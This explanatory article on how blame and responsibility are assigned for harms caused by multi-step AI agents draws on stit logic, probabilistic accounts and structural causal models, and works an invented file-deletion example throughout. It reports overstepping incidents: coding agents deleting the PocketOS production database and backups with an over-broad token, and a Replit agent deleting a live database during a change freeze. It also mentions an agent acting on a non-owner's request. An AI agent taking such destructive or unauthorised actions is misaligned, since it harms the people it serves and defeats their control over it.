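# Responsibility for Harms Caused by AI Agents Acting in Many Steps under Uncertainty

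## The question, the parties and a worked case

Responsibility for harms caused by AI agents is a problem in moral philosophy, law and computer science. It arises when something goes wrong while software carries out a task in many steps. Several people's choices have usually contributed to the harm, and so have the software's own steps and luck. The problem is to work out how much each choice contributed, who deserves blame and who must remedy the harm. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have defined agency, causation and blame precisely enough to apply the definitions by hand, but these definitions do not always agree.

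### AI agents and the parties around them

An AI agent is software built on a model, today usually a language model, that works on a task through a series of actions without a human deciding each step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the usual parts around the model: a system prompt, in which the developer sets out how the model should behave; tools, such as a browser or a bank account; and scaffolding, the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools. The trace of a run is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results.

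In April 2026 an agent of this kind deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company with a rental management platform. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that it deleted both with a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. According to SC Media, the agent ran into a credential mismatch in a test environment, used an access token with broad powers, and deleted a storage volume that also held the backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor. Anthropic had trained the model, Cursor's makers had built the agent around it, somebody had issued the token, and somebody had decided to keep the backups next to the data. A narrower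 token or a backup kept elsewhere would probably have saved the company's records, whatever the agent did.

Ezell and colleagues trace such incidents to a chain of causes. System factors, such as training or faulty scaffolding, predispose an agent to fail. Contextual factors, such as a vague task or more tool access than the task needs, then trigger the failure. The cause closest to the harm is what they call a cognitive error, a flaw in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term refers to a visible flaw in the agent's behavior and does not assume a human-like mind.

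The developer builds the model or agent, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it the task. One person or organization may have two or all three of these roles. A party is anyone or anything whose choices are being assessed, which here includes the AI agent. Counting the agent as a party leaves open whether anyone can sensibly blame it. It also leaves open whether some harms fall into a responsibility gap, where someone seems to deserve blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. Even among the people and organizations involved, it can be unclear who is responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) discusses an agent that acted on a request from someone other than its owner, and does not settle whether the fault lies with the owner, the person who made the request or the organization that deployed the agent.

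Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it predates AI agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and any one of them alone might not have killed anyone.

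### Kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain, retold in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*, to show that "responsible" has several meanings. The captain held the winter storms responsible for the loss of his ship. A criminal court found him responsible for negligence, a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he was also morally responsible for the deaths. A storm can be responsible only in the sense of causing a wreck, because it makes no choices and cannot be blamed or sued.

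A party is causally responsible for an outcome if its choice contributed to that outcome, whatever the party knew or intended. It is morally responsible if its relation to the outcome makes blame or praise fitting. Blameworthiness is how much blame a choice deserves, given what the party knew and what else it could have done. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or undergo punishment.

The other kinds of responsibility normally depend on causal responsibility. The reference entry *Causal Responsibility*, following the philosopher Nicole Vincent, treats it as a prerequisite of responsibility for an outcome, and treats responsibility for an outcome as a prerequisite of liability. The link to liability is looser than this suggests. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) note that the law may have good reason to separate responsibility from authorship of the harm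 because of the incentives this creates. A company can therefore owe damages without deserving moral blame.

All of this concerns harm already done. People also use "responsible" to mean having a duty, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a parent who is responsible for caring for a child. In this sense, the responsible person is the one who must prevent harm. Someone can have that duty without being responsible for the harm that occurs. For example, an engineer whose duty is to guard a database may do everything the job requires and still see a colleague destroy it.

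Accounts of blame often combine the two viewpoints. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) observe that causation depends on what happened, while blameworthiness, as they define it, depends only on what the party believed before it acted. They cite the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an act was largely by the actor's state of mind, but also consider the result when deciding on punishment.

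### The conditions of moral responsibility

Philosophers word the conditions for responsibility differently, but their lists overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. Braham and van Hees require an autonomous choice, a causal contribution, and a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Together, the lists contain four conditions: causal contribution, knowledge, control, and an available alternative.

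Ignorance can excuse an agent that causes harm, but the excuse is weaker if the agent could have checked before acting. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian hidden behind a building. The car's lack of information may excuse it, but less so if it could have found out what was around the corner from other vehicles or a camera on the building.

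People lack control when they act under coercion or compulsion, but a user can also lack it after giving a clear order. In July 2025, an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, with data on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). It did so during a freeze that was meant to prevent any changes but had not removed the agent's ability to make them.

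An alternative has to be both possible and reasonable. Braham and van Hees give the case of a driver who hands over a car at gunpoint and later learns it was used as the getaway car in a bank robbery. The driver could have refused, but nobody could fairly have demanded that.

### Frankfurt's objection

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argues against the view that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. He imagines that Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against the act, Black will use a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make him decide on it and do it. Jones does the act for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been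 without Black.

Frankfurt argues that Black's readiness to intervene does not help explain why Jones acted, since everything would have happened the same way without Black. An excuse should point to something that helps explain the act, so Frankfurt proposes a narrower rule, that a person is not morally responsible for an act if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise. He adds that a programmed machine could play Black's part. In a modern version, a supervising program might force an AI agent to delete a folder whenever the agent is about to keep it.

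*Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) shows that the replies have not led to agreement. Some defenders of the condition say that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have refrained from doing the act *on his own*. Frankfurt's allies answer that Black controls Jones in this alternative, so it can hardly be what makes Jones responsible. Other defenders ask about the sign by which Black foresees the decision. If the sign settles what Jones will do, an earlier cause has determined his decision and his responsibility becomes doubtful, but if it does not, Jones could still have decided differently.

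Most formal accounts keep the condition anyway. In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018), a group is to blame for an outcome if it happened and the group had a strategy to prevent it. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) applies the same idea to games with several moves, where the order of decisions matters. The condition is attractive partly because testing whether a choice mattered requires comparing it with another choice, and a model that lists every party's options already includes the alternatives to compare.

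The condition can also be weakened without being abandoned. Braham and van Hees ask whether the party could have avoided *being a cause* of the outcome, which is a weaker requirement than being able to prevent it. Suppose two snipers fire at the same victim, and either shot alone would have killed. The first could not have saved the victim, because the second was going to shoot regardless, but he could have avoided being a cause of the death by not firing, so he is responsible. This weaker condition works well when the backup is another party, but less well against Black, who acts through Jones himself, unless one adds that a decision forced by Black would not be Jones's autonomous choice.

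Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat the alternative as a matter of probability. If Jones were certain that Black could and would succeed, Jones's blameworthiness for the outcome would be zero, although he would still have caused and intended it. Frankfurt would reject that verdict, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept it and point out that such certainty is rare. For example, an army that plans to install its favorite candidate after a lost election may fail. The person who acted bears more blame when the backup is less certain to succeed. Safeguards and backups in software also sometimes fail, which is probably the best practical reason to keep the condition when the parties are developers, users and AI agents.

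### Three uncertainties

The same choice in the same circumstances can lead to harm on one occasion and not on another. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021) represent such situations as trees that branch at each decision and each chance event. In one example, a self-driving car approaches a deer. Swerving succeeds with a known probability. Holding steady ends in a crash unless the deer moves, and the probability that it will move is unknown, so they treat this as ambiguity rather than chance. They also argue that raising the probability of a harm is a ground of responsibility separate from causing the harm.

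A party may not know something that is already settled. Hiller and colleagues describe two components of a system, each able to run a costly test for a fault, where the later one cannot know whether the earlier one ran it. Their trees link the situations that a party cannot tell apart, and the party must choose the same action in all of them. More information can remove this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty due to chance.

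Dastani and Yazdanpanah distinguish what whoever assigns responsibility knows from what those who acted knew. An investigator often knows less. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases lack the agents' activity logs, that developers may delete logs after a limited time (30 days by default at Anthropic in 2025), and that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process behind its actions. The investigator does know the outcome, but that knowledge should not affect the judgment of what the parties should have foreseen.

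### The deleted-records case

An invented example with simple numbers allows a fair comparison of the accounts. A developer builds and deploys an AI agent that manages files. The agent has a setting that makes it ask the user for confirmation before deleting anything, but the developer ships it with that setting off. A user asks the agent to free up storage and gives it write access, which permits deletion, instead of read-only access. The agent finds a folder that looks unused and deletes it, although it could have checked first whether anyone or anything still relied on it. The folder was in use, and its records are permanently lost.

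The developer, the user and the agent, in that order, each make one choice between two options. The choices resemble the links in Ezell and colleagues' chain: a flaw in the system, excessive access to tools, and finally an error by the agent.

Three of the probabilities are assumed, not measured. The folder is in use with probability 0.2. If it is in use, a check misses this with probability 0.05, and a user who has to confirm the deletion misses it with probability 0.1. The case also assumes that the two misses are independent, that detecting the problem always stops the deletion, and that read-only access makes deletion impossible. The other figures come from multiplying these probabilities.

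| Choices | Chance of loss before the run | Chance of loss given that the folder is in use |
|---|---|---|
| As things were done: confirmation off, write access, no check | 0.2 | 1 |
| Same, but confirmation on | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Same, but with a check | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Same, but with confirmation and a check | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Read-only access, whatever the others do | 0 | 0 |

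The most doubtful assumption is that the check and the user's approval fail independently. A user who sees that the agent has already checked the folder may approve the deletion without much thought. If users missed every case that the check missed, the risk would stay at 0.01, the same as with the check alone. People also get used to warnings. A Therac-25 operator testified that she had grown accustomed to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. The zero for read-only access covers only what the agent can do, not the risk that the user later deletes the same folder by hand.

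The figure of 0.2 describes different uncertainties at different times. For the developer, who ships the agent before anyone has picked out this folder, it is a frequency across many future runs. About 20 in 100 runs like this one would end in a loss, even if all three parties made the same choices each time. By the time the agent reaches the folder, whether acting on it would cause a loss is already settled, and 0.2 measures only the agent's ignorance.

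An investigator who knows that the folder was in use uses the right-hand column. A check would have saved the records with probability 0.95, and a request for confirmation would have saved them with probability 0.9. Even a complete trace cannot show whether the check would have failed on this particular folder, because the agent never ran it.

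## Seeing to it that: responsibility in logics of choice

Stit logic is a formal theory of action named after the phrase "sees to it that". A party sees to it that something is true when its choice guarantees that outcome, whatever the other parties do and however chance turns out. The theory represents a choice only by the futures it leaves open, without describing what the action consists of. Philosophers developed the theory to analyze agency in general, and logicians have since built several definitions of responsibility on it.

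### Moments, histories and choices

Stit logic represents time as a tree. Müller (2014), in *Nuel Belnap on Indeterminism and Free Action*, traces the idea to a suggestion that Saul Kripke made in 1958, which Arthur Prior developed and Thomason made precise in 1970. Each point in the tree is a moment, and each complete path through it is a history, or full course of events. Several histories can run through the same moment because the future is open, but once they split they never merge, because the past is fixed. A statement about the future can be true on one history and false on another, so logicians evaluate every statement relative to both a moment and a history.

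A party's options at a moment partition the histories running through that moment into groups called cells, with each history in exactly one cell. Choosing an option keeps the histories in one cell and rules out the rest. *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) gives an example with six histories and a man, Mitya, who has three options. The first keeps histories 1, 2 and 3, and his arm is up in all of them. The second keeps only history 4, where his arm is down. The third keeps histories 5 and 6, and his arm is up only in history 5. If Mitya takes the first option, he sees to it that his arm is up. If he takes the third and his arm goes up, he does not see to it, because the same choice could have ended with his arm down.

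Logicians write [α]φ for "party α sees to it that φ", which is true when φ holds in every history in the cell that α chose. This has the odd consequence that everyone sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4, since that holds in every history. The deliberative operator avoids this by adding a second condition. The formula □φ means that φ is settled, or holds in every history through the moment, and α deliberatively sees to it that φ when [α]φ is true and □φ is false. The name is a little misleading because, as Ramírez Abarca points out, the operator requires only that things could have gone otherwise, not that the party acted consciously or on purpose.

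Groups work the same way as individuals. A group's choice leaves only the histories that lie in every member's chosen cell, so a group can guarantee something that no member could guarantee alone.

The three two-way choices in the deleted-records case give eight combinations. Within each combination, chance determines whether the folder is in use, whether a check would miss the problem and whether a user who had to confirm would miss it, so there are eight histories per combination and 64 in all. The choices the parties made (confirmation off, write access, no check) leave eight histories possible, and the records disappear in four of them. This version treats the three choices as simultaneous, although the parties made them at different times.

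### Independence of simultaneous choices

Stit logic also requires that choices different parties make at the same moment can always occur together (Belnap and Perloff, *In the realm of agents*). Whichever cell each party picks, at least one history lies in all the chosen cells. Sergot (2021), in *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit*, collects logicians' reasons for this requirement. Ming Xu holds that a party's option is real only if taking it is up to that party alone. Belnap and Perloff allow one party's options to depend on another's choice only when that choice lies in the causal past.

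It follows that no party can make another party do something by a simultaneous choice. Suppose that α's choice guarantees that β sees to it that φ, but that φ fails in some history through the moment. That history belongs to one of β's options, and by independence β could have taken that option while α made the same choice. But then β would not have seen to it that φ, which contradicts the guarantee. So φ must already have been settled.

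The deleted-records case meets the requirement only because it describes the AI agent's options as checking and not checking, which are both possible under either kind of access. If the options were deleting and not deleting, the user could make deletion impossible by granting read-only access.

### Three definitions of responsibility

Streit's *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT* compares three ways to define responsibility with these tools. Each definition applies to a single party or to a group. The definitions differ in what the party could do and in whether the other parties' choices stay fixed.

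- **Active responsibility.** The party's choice guaranteed the outcome, and the outcome was avoidable. This is the deliberative operator: [G]φ ∧ ¬□φ.
- **Passive responsibility with the others free.** The outcome happened, and the party had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others did: φ ∧ ◇[G]¬φ, where ◇ means "it was possible that". Bentzen proposed this definition in 2012. Naumov and Tao (2023), in *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games*, call it counterfactual responsibility.
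- **Passive responsibility with the others fixed.** The outcome happened, and the party had an option that would have prevented it given what the others actually did. Sergot writes this as φ ∧ ⟨Ag∖G⟩[Ag]¬φ, where Ag is the set of all parties and Ag∖G is everyone outside the group G.

When agents choose independently, an option that prevents the harm whatever the others do also prevents it given what they actually did. So any agent who is passively responsible when the others' choices are left open is also passively responsible when those choices are held fixed. Streit constructs a small model without independence in which this implication fails.

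In Streit's Car case, Alice and Bob push a parked car downhill into a wall, and neither is strong enough to do it alone. As a pair, they are responsible under all three definitions. Neither is actively responsible alone, because the other might not have pushed, but each is passively responsible, because the car would have stayed where it was if either had not pushed.

In the Vase case, Alice carries a vase outside, where it is ruined by rain that fell by chance. Bob could have carried it out too, but did not. Alice is not actively responsible, because it might not have rained. She is not passively responsible if the others' choices are left free, because Bob might have taken the vase out after she left it inside. With Bob's actual choice fixed, she could have saved the vase by leaving it alone, so she is passively responsible in Sergot's sense and Bob is not. Most people would agree with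 that verdict, and Sergot uses the case to support his definition.

Streit's Blanks case is a counterexample to all three definitions. Alice and Bob must shoot an innocent person, but each may secretly load a blank. One bullet might kill the victim, and two certainly will. Both load bullets, and the victim dies. Alice did not guarantee the death by herself, since Bob might have loaded a blank. She could not have guaranteed the victim's survival either, whether or not Bob's choice is held fixed, because his bullet alone might have killed. The same holds for Bob. None of the definitions makes either of them individually responsible, although each chose to fire a bullet.

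An agent can also have active responsibility without passive responsibility, or the reverse, when nothing depends on chance. Naumov and Tao borrow an example from Halpern in which company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, neither company guarantees the deaths, but either could have prevented them. If it takes 50, each company guarantees the deaths and neither could have prevented them. If it takes 80, company A guarantees the deaths and could have prevented them, while company B neither guarantees them nor could have prevented them.

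Naumov and Tao prove that counterfactual responsibility can be defined in terms of seeing to it, but not the reverse. A party is counterfactually responsible for an outcome exactly when the outcome happened and the party saw to it that the party did *not* see to the outcome's prevention. To show that the reverse definition is impossible, they describe two games in which Alice takes the same action and gets the same result, but the action guarantees the result in only one of them. No statement about counterfactual responsibility and knowledge distinguishes the two situations. An investigator who establishes only who could have prevented a harm therefore may not be able to work out who made it certain.

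### The verdicts on the deleted records

Nobody is actively responsible for the loss, because even all three parties together did not guarantee it. The folder might have been unused, in which case deleting it would have harmed no one.

Under both definitions of passive responsibility, the user alone is responsible. Read-only access would have ruled out the loss whatever the developer and the AI agent did. Confirmation and a check can each miss the problem, and even with both in place a 0.001 chance of loss remains. Like the shooters in the Blanks case, the developer and the agent each had an option that would have made the harm less likely without ruling it out.

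This result is harsh on the user and depends on two features of the model. One is the assumption that read-only access never fails. If a software fault let the agent delete a read-only folder once in a million runs, the user could no longer have guaranteed the records' safety, and nobody would be passively responsible. It is hard to believe that such a small fault should clear the user completely.

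The other feature is the list of options. In the case, the AI agent can only check or not check. If it could also leave the folder alone, it could have prevented the loss for certain, and it would be passively responsible under both definitions. So would the developer, if not shipping the agent were an option. Most parties can prevent most harms by doing nothing, so whoever applies these definitions must first decide which options were reasonable.

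### Adding probability

Huffer (2007) had already objected that stit logic gives counterintuitive results when outcomes are uncertain. Under Huffer's alternative operators, a party counts as the agent of an outcome if the outcome happened and depended on the party's course of action, even if that course of action did not guarantee it. Others kept the stit framework and made it quantitative.

*Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic* (Broersen 2011) starts from the observation that actions can fail. For example, someone may choose to open a door, unaware that somebody on the other side is holding it shut. Broersen treats nature as one of the parties and gives each party probabilistic beliefs about what every other party is choosing at that moment. Because the choices are independent, he multiplies these probabilities to get the chance of each combined result, then adds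 the chances of the results in which φ holds to get the choice's chance of success. His operator [α xstit≥c]φ is true when that chance is at least c. When c is 1, it coincides with the ordinary stit operator.

When the AI agent reaches the folder, the developer and the user have already chosen, and only the state of the folder is uncertain. If the agent's beliefs match the numbers in the case, deleting at once has a 0.8 chance of leaving the records unharmed, whereas checking would have had a 0.99 chance.

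Broersen uses the same framework to define an attempt. A choice is an attempt at φ if no alternative has a higher chance of bringing about φ and at least one has a lower chance. The size of the chance does not matter. Buying a lottery ticket is an attempt to win the jackpot, although it will almost certainly fail, because not buying one gives no chance of winning. Each of the three parties had a safer option and did not take it, so on this definition none of them attempted to keep the records safe, which seems a fair description.

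Each party's choice also had the higher chance of *losing* the records, so the definition counts it as an attempt to lose them, even though nobody in the story was trying to do that. The definition depends only on chances, but an attempt in the ordinary sense requires an intention, for which stit logicians have separate operators.

Streit applies probability directly to responsibility. He assigns a weight to every history. To find the chance of an outcome under a given choice, he takes the histories that the choice leaves possible and divides the weight of those with the outcome by the weight of them all. On his account, a party is responsible for a harm if the harm happened and its chance under the party's actual choice, *k*, is greater than its chance under some alternative the party had, *c*. As before, one can calculate these chances with the others' choices either fixed or free.

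If the other parties' choices are held fixed, *k* is 0.2 for every party in the deleted-records case, while *c* is 0.02 for the developer, 0.01 for the AI agent and 0 for the user. All three are now responsible. Switching confirmation off multiplied the risk by 10, and skipping the check multiplied it by 20.

If the others' choices are not held fixed, the calculation also requires weights for their possible choices. Suppose users grant write access half the time and agents check half the time, each independently of the rest. The chance of loss is then 0.0525 with confirmation off and 0.00525 with it on. The ratio is still 10, as it would be for any weights as long as the choices are statistically independent.

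Stit independence does not guarantee that, because it makes every combination of choices possible but allows some combinations to be much more common than others. Suppose that agents skip the check in 99 of 100 runs when confirmation is on, because a person will look anyway, and perform it in 99 of 100 runs when confirmation is off. Among runs with write access, the chance of loss is about 0.012 with confirmation off and 0.020 with it on. A developer who had confirmation off therefore picked the safer setting on average, and is not responsible when the others' choices are not held fixed. But on the occasion that went wrong, the agent skipped its check, and with that choice held fixed, having confirmation off made the loss ten times as likely as having it on.

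Streit does not think either calculation is correct in general. It makes sense to hold the others' choices fixed if a party knows what they will do, and to leave them free if it does not. This suggests treating the parties in the example differently. The developer ships the agent without knowing how any particular run will go, while the AI agent acts last and can probably find out that it has write access and that nobody will have to confirm.

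### The older definitions as limiting cases

The probabilistic definitions also explain why the older ones disagree. Streit shows that each older definition is a special case of a probabilistic one, with *k* or *c* at an extreme value. When the other agents' choices are left free, setting *k* to 1 gives active responsibility, where the choice made the harm certain and an alternative would not have, and setting *c* to 0 gives passive responsibility, where an alternative would have made the harm impossible. When the other agents' choices are held fixed, setting *c* to 0 gives Sergot's definition.

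That leaves one combination, *k* equal to 1 with the others' choices fixed, which Streit believes is new. A party is responsible in this sense if, given what the others did, its choice made the harm certain and an alternative would have left some chance of avoiding it. This handles the Blanks case because, given Bob's bullet, Alice's made the death certain, and a blank would have given the victim a chance.

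In the Vase case, Alice is responsible under both probabilistic definitions if the weather and Bob's choice do not depend on hers. Only the all-or-nothing versions give different results, so the case favors Sergot's definition less than it first seems to. Streit concludes that counterexamples cannot settle which of the older definitions is best, because they all have some.

In the deleted-records case, *k* is 0.2, so nobody is actively responsible, and only the user has an alternative with *c* equal to 0. That value of *k* applies before anyone knows whether the folder is in use. If an investigator takes it as given that the folder is in use, *k* is 1, and *c* is 0.1 for the developer, 0.05 for the AI agent and 0 for the user. The table shows who is responsible on each basis. Its probabilistic rows assume that the choices are statistically independent.

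| Definition | Folder's use left to chance | Folder's use already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Active, others free | Nobody | All three together, nobody alone |
| Active, others fixed | Nobody | Developer, user and AI agent |
| Passive, others free | User | User |
| Passive, others fixed | User | User |
| Probabilistic, others free | Developer, user and AI agent | Developer, user and AI agent |
| Probabilistic, others fixed | Developer, user and AI agent | Developer, user and AI agent |

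Streit's new definition has a practical advantage here. Once the folder's use is settled, it identifies all three parties without requiring the investigator to estimate how often checks or confirmations fail. The investigator only needs to know that each check or confirmation could have worked.

### Harm several steps ahead

In fact the three parties chose in turn, and the AI agent came last. When it reached the folder, confirmation was off, write access was in place and the folder was in use. The records were lost in every history in which it deleted without checking, and survived in some histories in which it checked. So at that moment the AI agent, by itself, deliberatively saw to it that the records were lost. The earlier verdict that nobody had done so depended on treating the other parties' choices and the state of the folder as still open.

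*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* discusses this kind of result under the name "achievement seeing-to-it". A party achieves an outcome when its choice removes the last possibility of a different outcome. In a game where players move one after another and nothing is left to chance, there is exactly one such party for any avoidable outcome. But achieving an outcome can be a poor basis for credit or blame. The paper gives the example of a doctor who leaves a dangerously ill patient unattended for six days, then on the seventh gives a cure that is sure to work. The doctor achieves the recovery but hardly deserves praise for ensuring it, because the patient could have died on any of the earlier days.

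An alternative is to assess whole strategies, which are plans for what a party will do at each of its turns. The paper gives the example of pardons in Montana, where a board first denies or recommends clemency and, if the board recommends it, the governor can grant or refuse it. If the board denies clemency, a governor who had planned to refuse it anyway had a strategy that guaranteed the prisoner would stay in prison. But nobody else can know about the plan, because the governor never had a turn, and holding the governor responsible would mean punishing them for a thought.

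Under the paper's own definition, a party is responsible for seeing to an outcome if it could have guaranteed the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and finally removed the last possibility of any other outcome. The board is responsible for the prisoner's staying in prison if it denies clemency, and the governor is responsible if the board recommends clemency and the governor refuses. In the deleted-records case, with chance treated as an extra player, nobody meets the definition. The AI agent removed the last possibility of saving the records, but it could not have guaranteed the loss from the start, because the user might have granted read-only access.

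*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) extends passive responsibility to strategies. A party is passively responsible for an outcome if a different strategy of its own would have avoided it while the others kept theirs. The others' actions can still change even though their strategies stay fixed. For example, if an agent's strategy is to skip its check whenever confirmation is on, a developer who switches confirmation on also changes what the agent does.

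*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) distinguishes responsibility judged against the environment's strategy from responsibility judged on a history alone. The distinction matters for AI agents because a trace records a history, which shows what the agent did in the situations that arose but usually not what it would have done in others. For software, one can sometimes find that out by reading a fixed program or running the agent again with different settings.

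Researchers are still adding time to stit logic. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) presents a logic with time steps in which a duty can persist from one step to the next. Rong and Ding prove the logic decidable, meaning a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given formula is valid.

### Whether, and how much

All these definitions, including the probabilistic ones, give a yes-or-no answer. Streit's principle applies equally to a user who could have reduced the risk from 0.2 to 0 and to one who could have reduced it only to 0.199. The factors of 10 and 20 come from the probabilities and do not affect the answer.

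Responsibility could be measured by such factors, but also by differences in risk. Skipping the check was twice as bad as switching confirmation off when measured as a ratio, but almost equally bad when measured as a difference, since a check would have lowered the risk by 0.19 and confirmation by 0.18. Read-only access would have lowered it by 0.20. Stit logic gives no reason to prefer either measure.

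Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, contrast their approach with stit logic. They model parties that may choose at random at each of many steps, and calculate a quantity for each party from how the probability of the outcome depends on that party's strategy.

### Choices that depend on other choices

Stit independence covers only simultaneous choices. It rules out one party's choice determining what another chooses at the same moment. An AI agent can satisfy this condition even though its choices depend heavily on its developer, who trained it and wrote its system prompt, and on its user, who told it what to do. Training and instructions come earlier, and earlier choices may remove an option or make one overwhelmingly likely. A supervising program that overrides the agent must be modeled as acting earlier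 or later than the agent, or as part of it.

Independence also does little to show whether the agent is free. *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic* (Broersen and Meyer, 2014) describes it as expressing freedom of choice, as distinct from freedom of will and freedom of action. When we give the AI agent two options in a model, we assume that it could have taken either. If training had left it with only one, it would not be responsible under any of the definitions above, since they all compare the actual choice with an alternative.

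It can be hard to say how many options an agent had. Suppose that an agent whose output is partly random is given the same task 100 times and checks the folder in only five runs. One could say that it had two options and usually took the worse one, or that it had a single option whose result was a matter of chance. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes how to translate Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model of agents that learn from rewards, into stit models by treating the available actions as the agent's choices. This gives a uniform way to build the model, but it does not settle how many options the agent had, because the decision process already specifies which actions are available.

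Sergot gives an example of what can go wrong when actions depend on each other. A man on a tall building may jump, and an onlooker screams only if he does. The model treats the jump and the scream as simultaneous. In every history in which the onlooker screams, the man dies, and his death could have been avoided, so the onlooker "sees to it" that he dies by screaming. The model is identical to one in which the onlooker is a sniper who shoots the man as he falls. By the same reasoning, a monitoring program that sends an alert only when an agent deletes live data would share responsibility for every loss it reported.

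The independence requirement rules out this model, because in it the onlooker cannot scream while the man stays put. Placing the scream after the jump also solves the problem, since the death is then already settled when the onlooker screams. Sergot does not consider this a complete remedy, because people sometimes have good reason to treat actions that happen in sequence as simultaneous. He tentatively proposes holding fixed only those actions of others that do not causally depend on the party's own. But a stit model does not show which actions those are. It records which choices can occur together and what follows from them, and two actions may always occur together even though neither causes the other.

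## Which steps actually caused the harm

Unlike stit models, structural causal models show which events bring about which others. Philosophers and computer scientists have used them to define an "actual cause", meaning a cause of a particular outcome, such as the loss of one folder. The fact that unchecked deletions often destroy data does not establish what caused a particular loss.

### Structural causal models and the but-for test

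A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Each equation determines the value of the variable on its left from the values of those on its right, but not the reverse. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, from endogenous variables, whose values the model determines. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables.

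In the deleted-records case, three exogenous variables represent luck. F is 1 if the folder is in use, C is 1 if a check would miss this, and U is 1 if a user asked to confirm would miss it. The parties' choices are D (1 if the developer leaves confirmation off), W (1 if the user grants write access) and N (1 if the AI agent does not check). The equation for the loss of the records is

L = F ∧ W ∧ (N ∨ C) ∧ (D ∨ U)

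where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". For a loss to occur, the folder must be in use, the agent must have write access, and each safeguard must be either absent or ineffective.

An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. To find out what would have happened with read-only access, we set W to 0 and solve the equations again in the same context. Comparing past runs with and without write access would not answer this question, because users who grant read-only access may differ in other ways, such as keeping tidier folders.

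Under the but-for test, which courts use, a choice is a cause of an outcome if both occurred and changing the choice in some way would have prevented the outcome. If the folder was in use, the user's choice passes this test in every context. The agent's choice passes if a check would have worked (C = 0), and the developer's passes if the user would have noticed the problem (U = 0). The test resembles passive responsibility with the others' choices held fixed, but it also holds luck fixed and allows later events to differ as a result of the changed choice.

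### Backup causes

The but-for test fails in cases that philosophers call pre-emption, where something else would have produced the same outcome if the actual cause had not. In the standard example, which Halpern takes from the philosophers Paul and Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown. Her throw is therefore not a but-for cause, although it broke the bottle.

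Now suppose a nightly script with its own permissions would have deleted the folder an hour after the AI agent did. If read-only access, a check or a request for confirmation had stopped the agent, the script would still have deleted the folder. The records would have been gone by morning whatever the three parties did, so none of their choices is a but-for cause of the loss.

Treating the loss of the records at eleven as a different outcome from their loss at midnight would restore the but-for test, but it would also make anything that affected the timing a cause, including a slow connection that delayed the deletion by a second. It would still not help a customer who asks why the records were missing in the morning.

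### Halpern's modified definition

Halpern's definition is the third version of one that he first published with the computer scientist Judea Pearl in 2001. It keeps the but-for comparison but allows some events to stay as they actually were. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

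- **AC1.** X = x and φ both happened.
- **AC2.** There are other values x′ for X, and a set of variables Z with actual values z, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ and Z had stayed at z. In symbols, [X ← x′, Z ← z]¬φ.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, which means that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

Since Z can be empty, a single choice that is a but-for cause is always an actual cause. AC3 keeps irrelevant events from being included in a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

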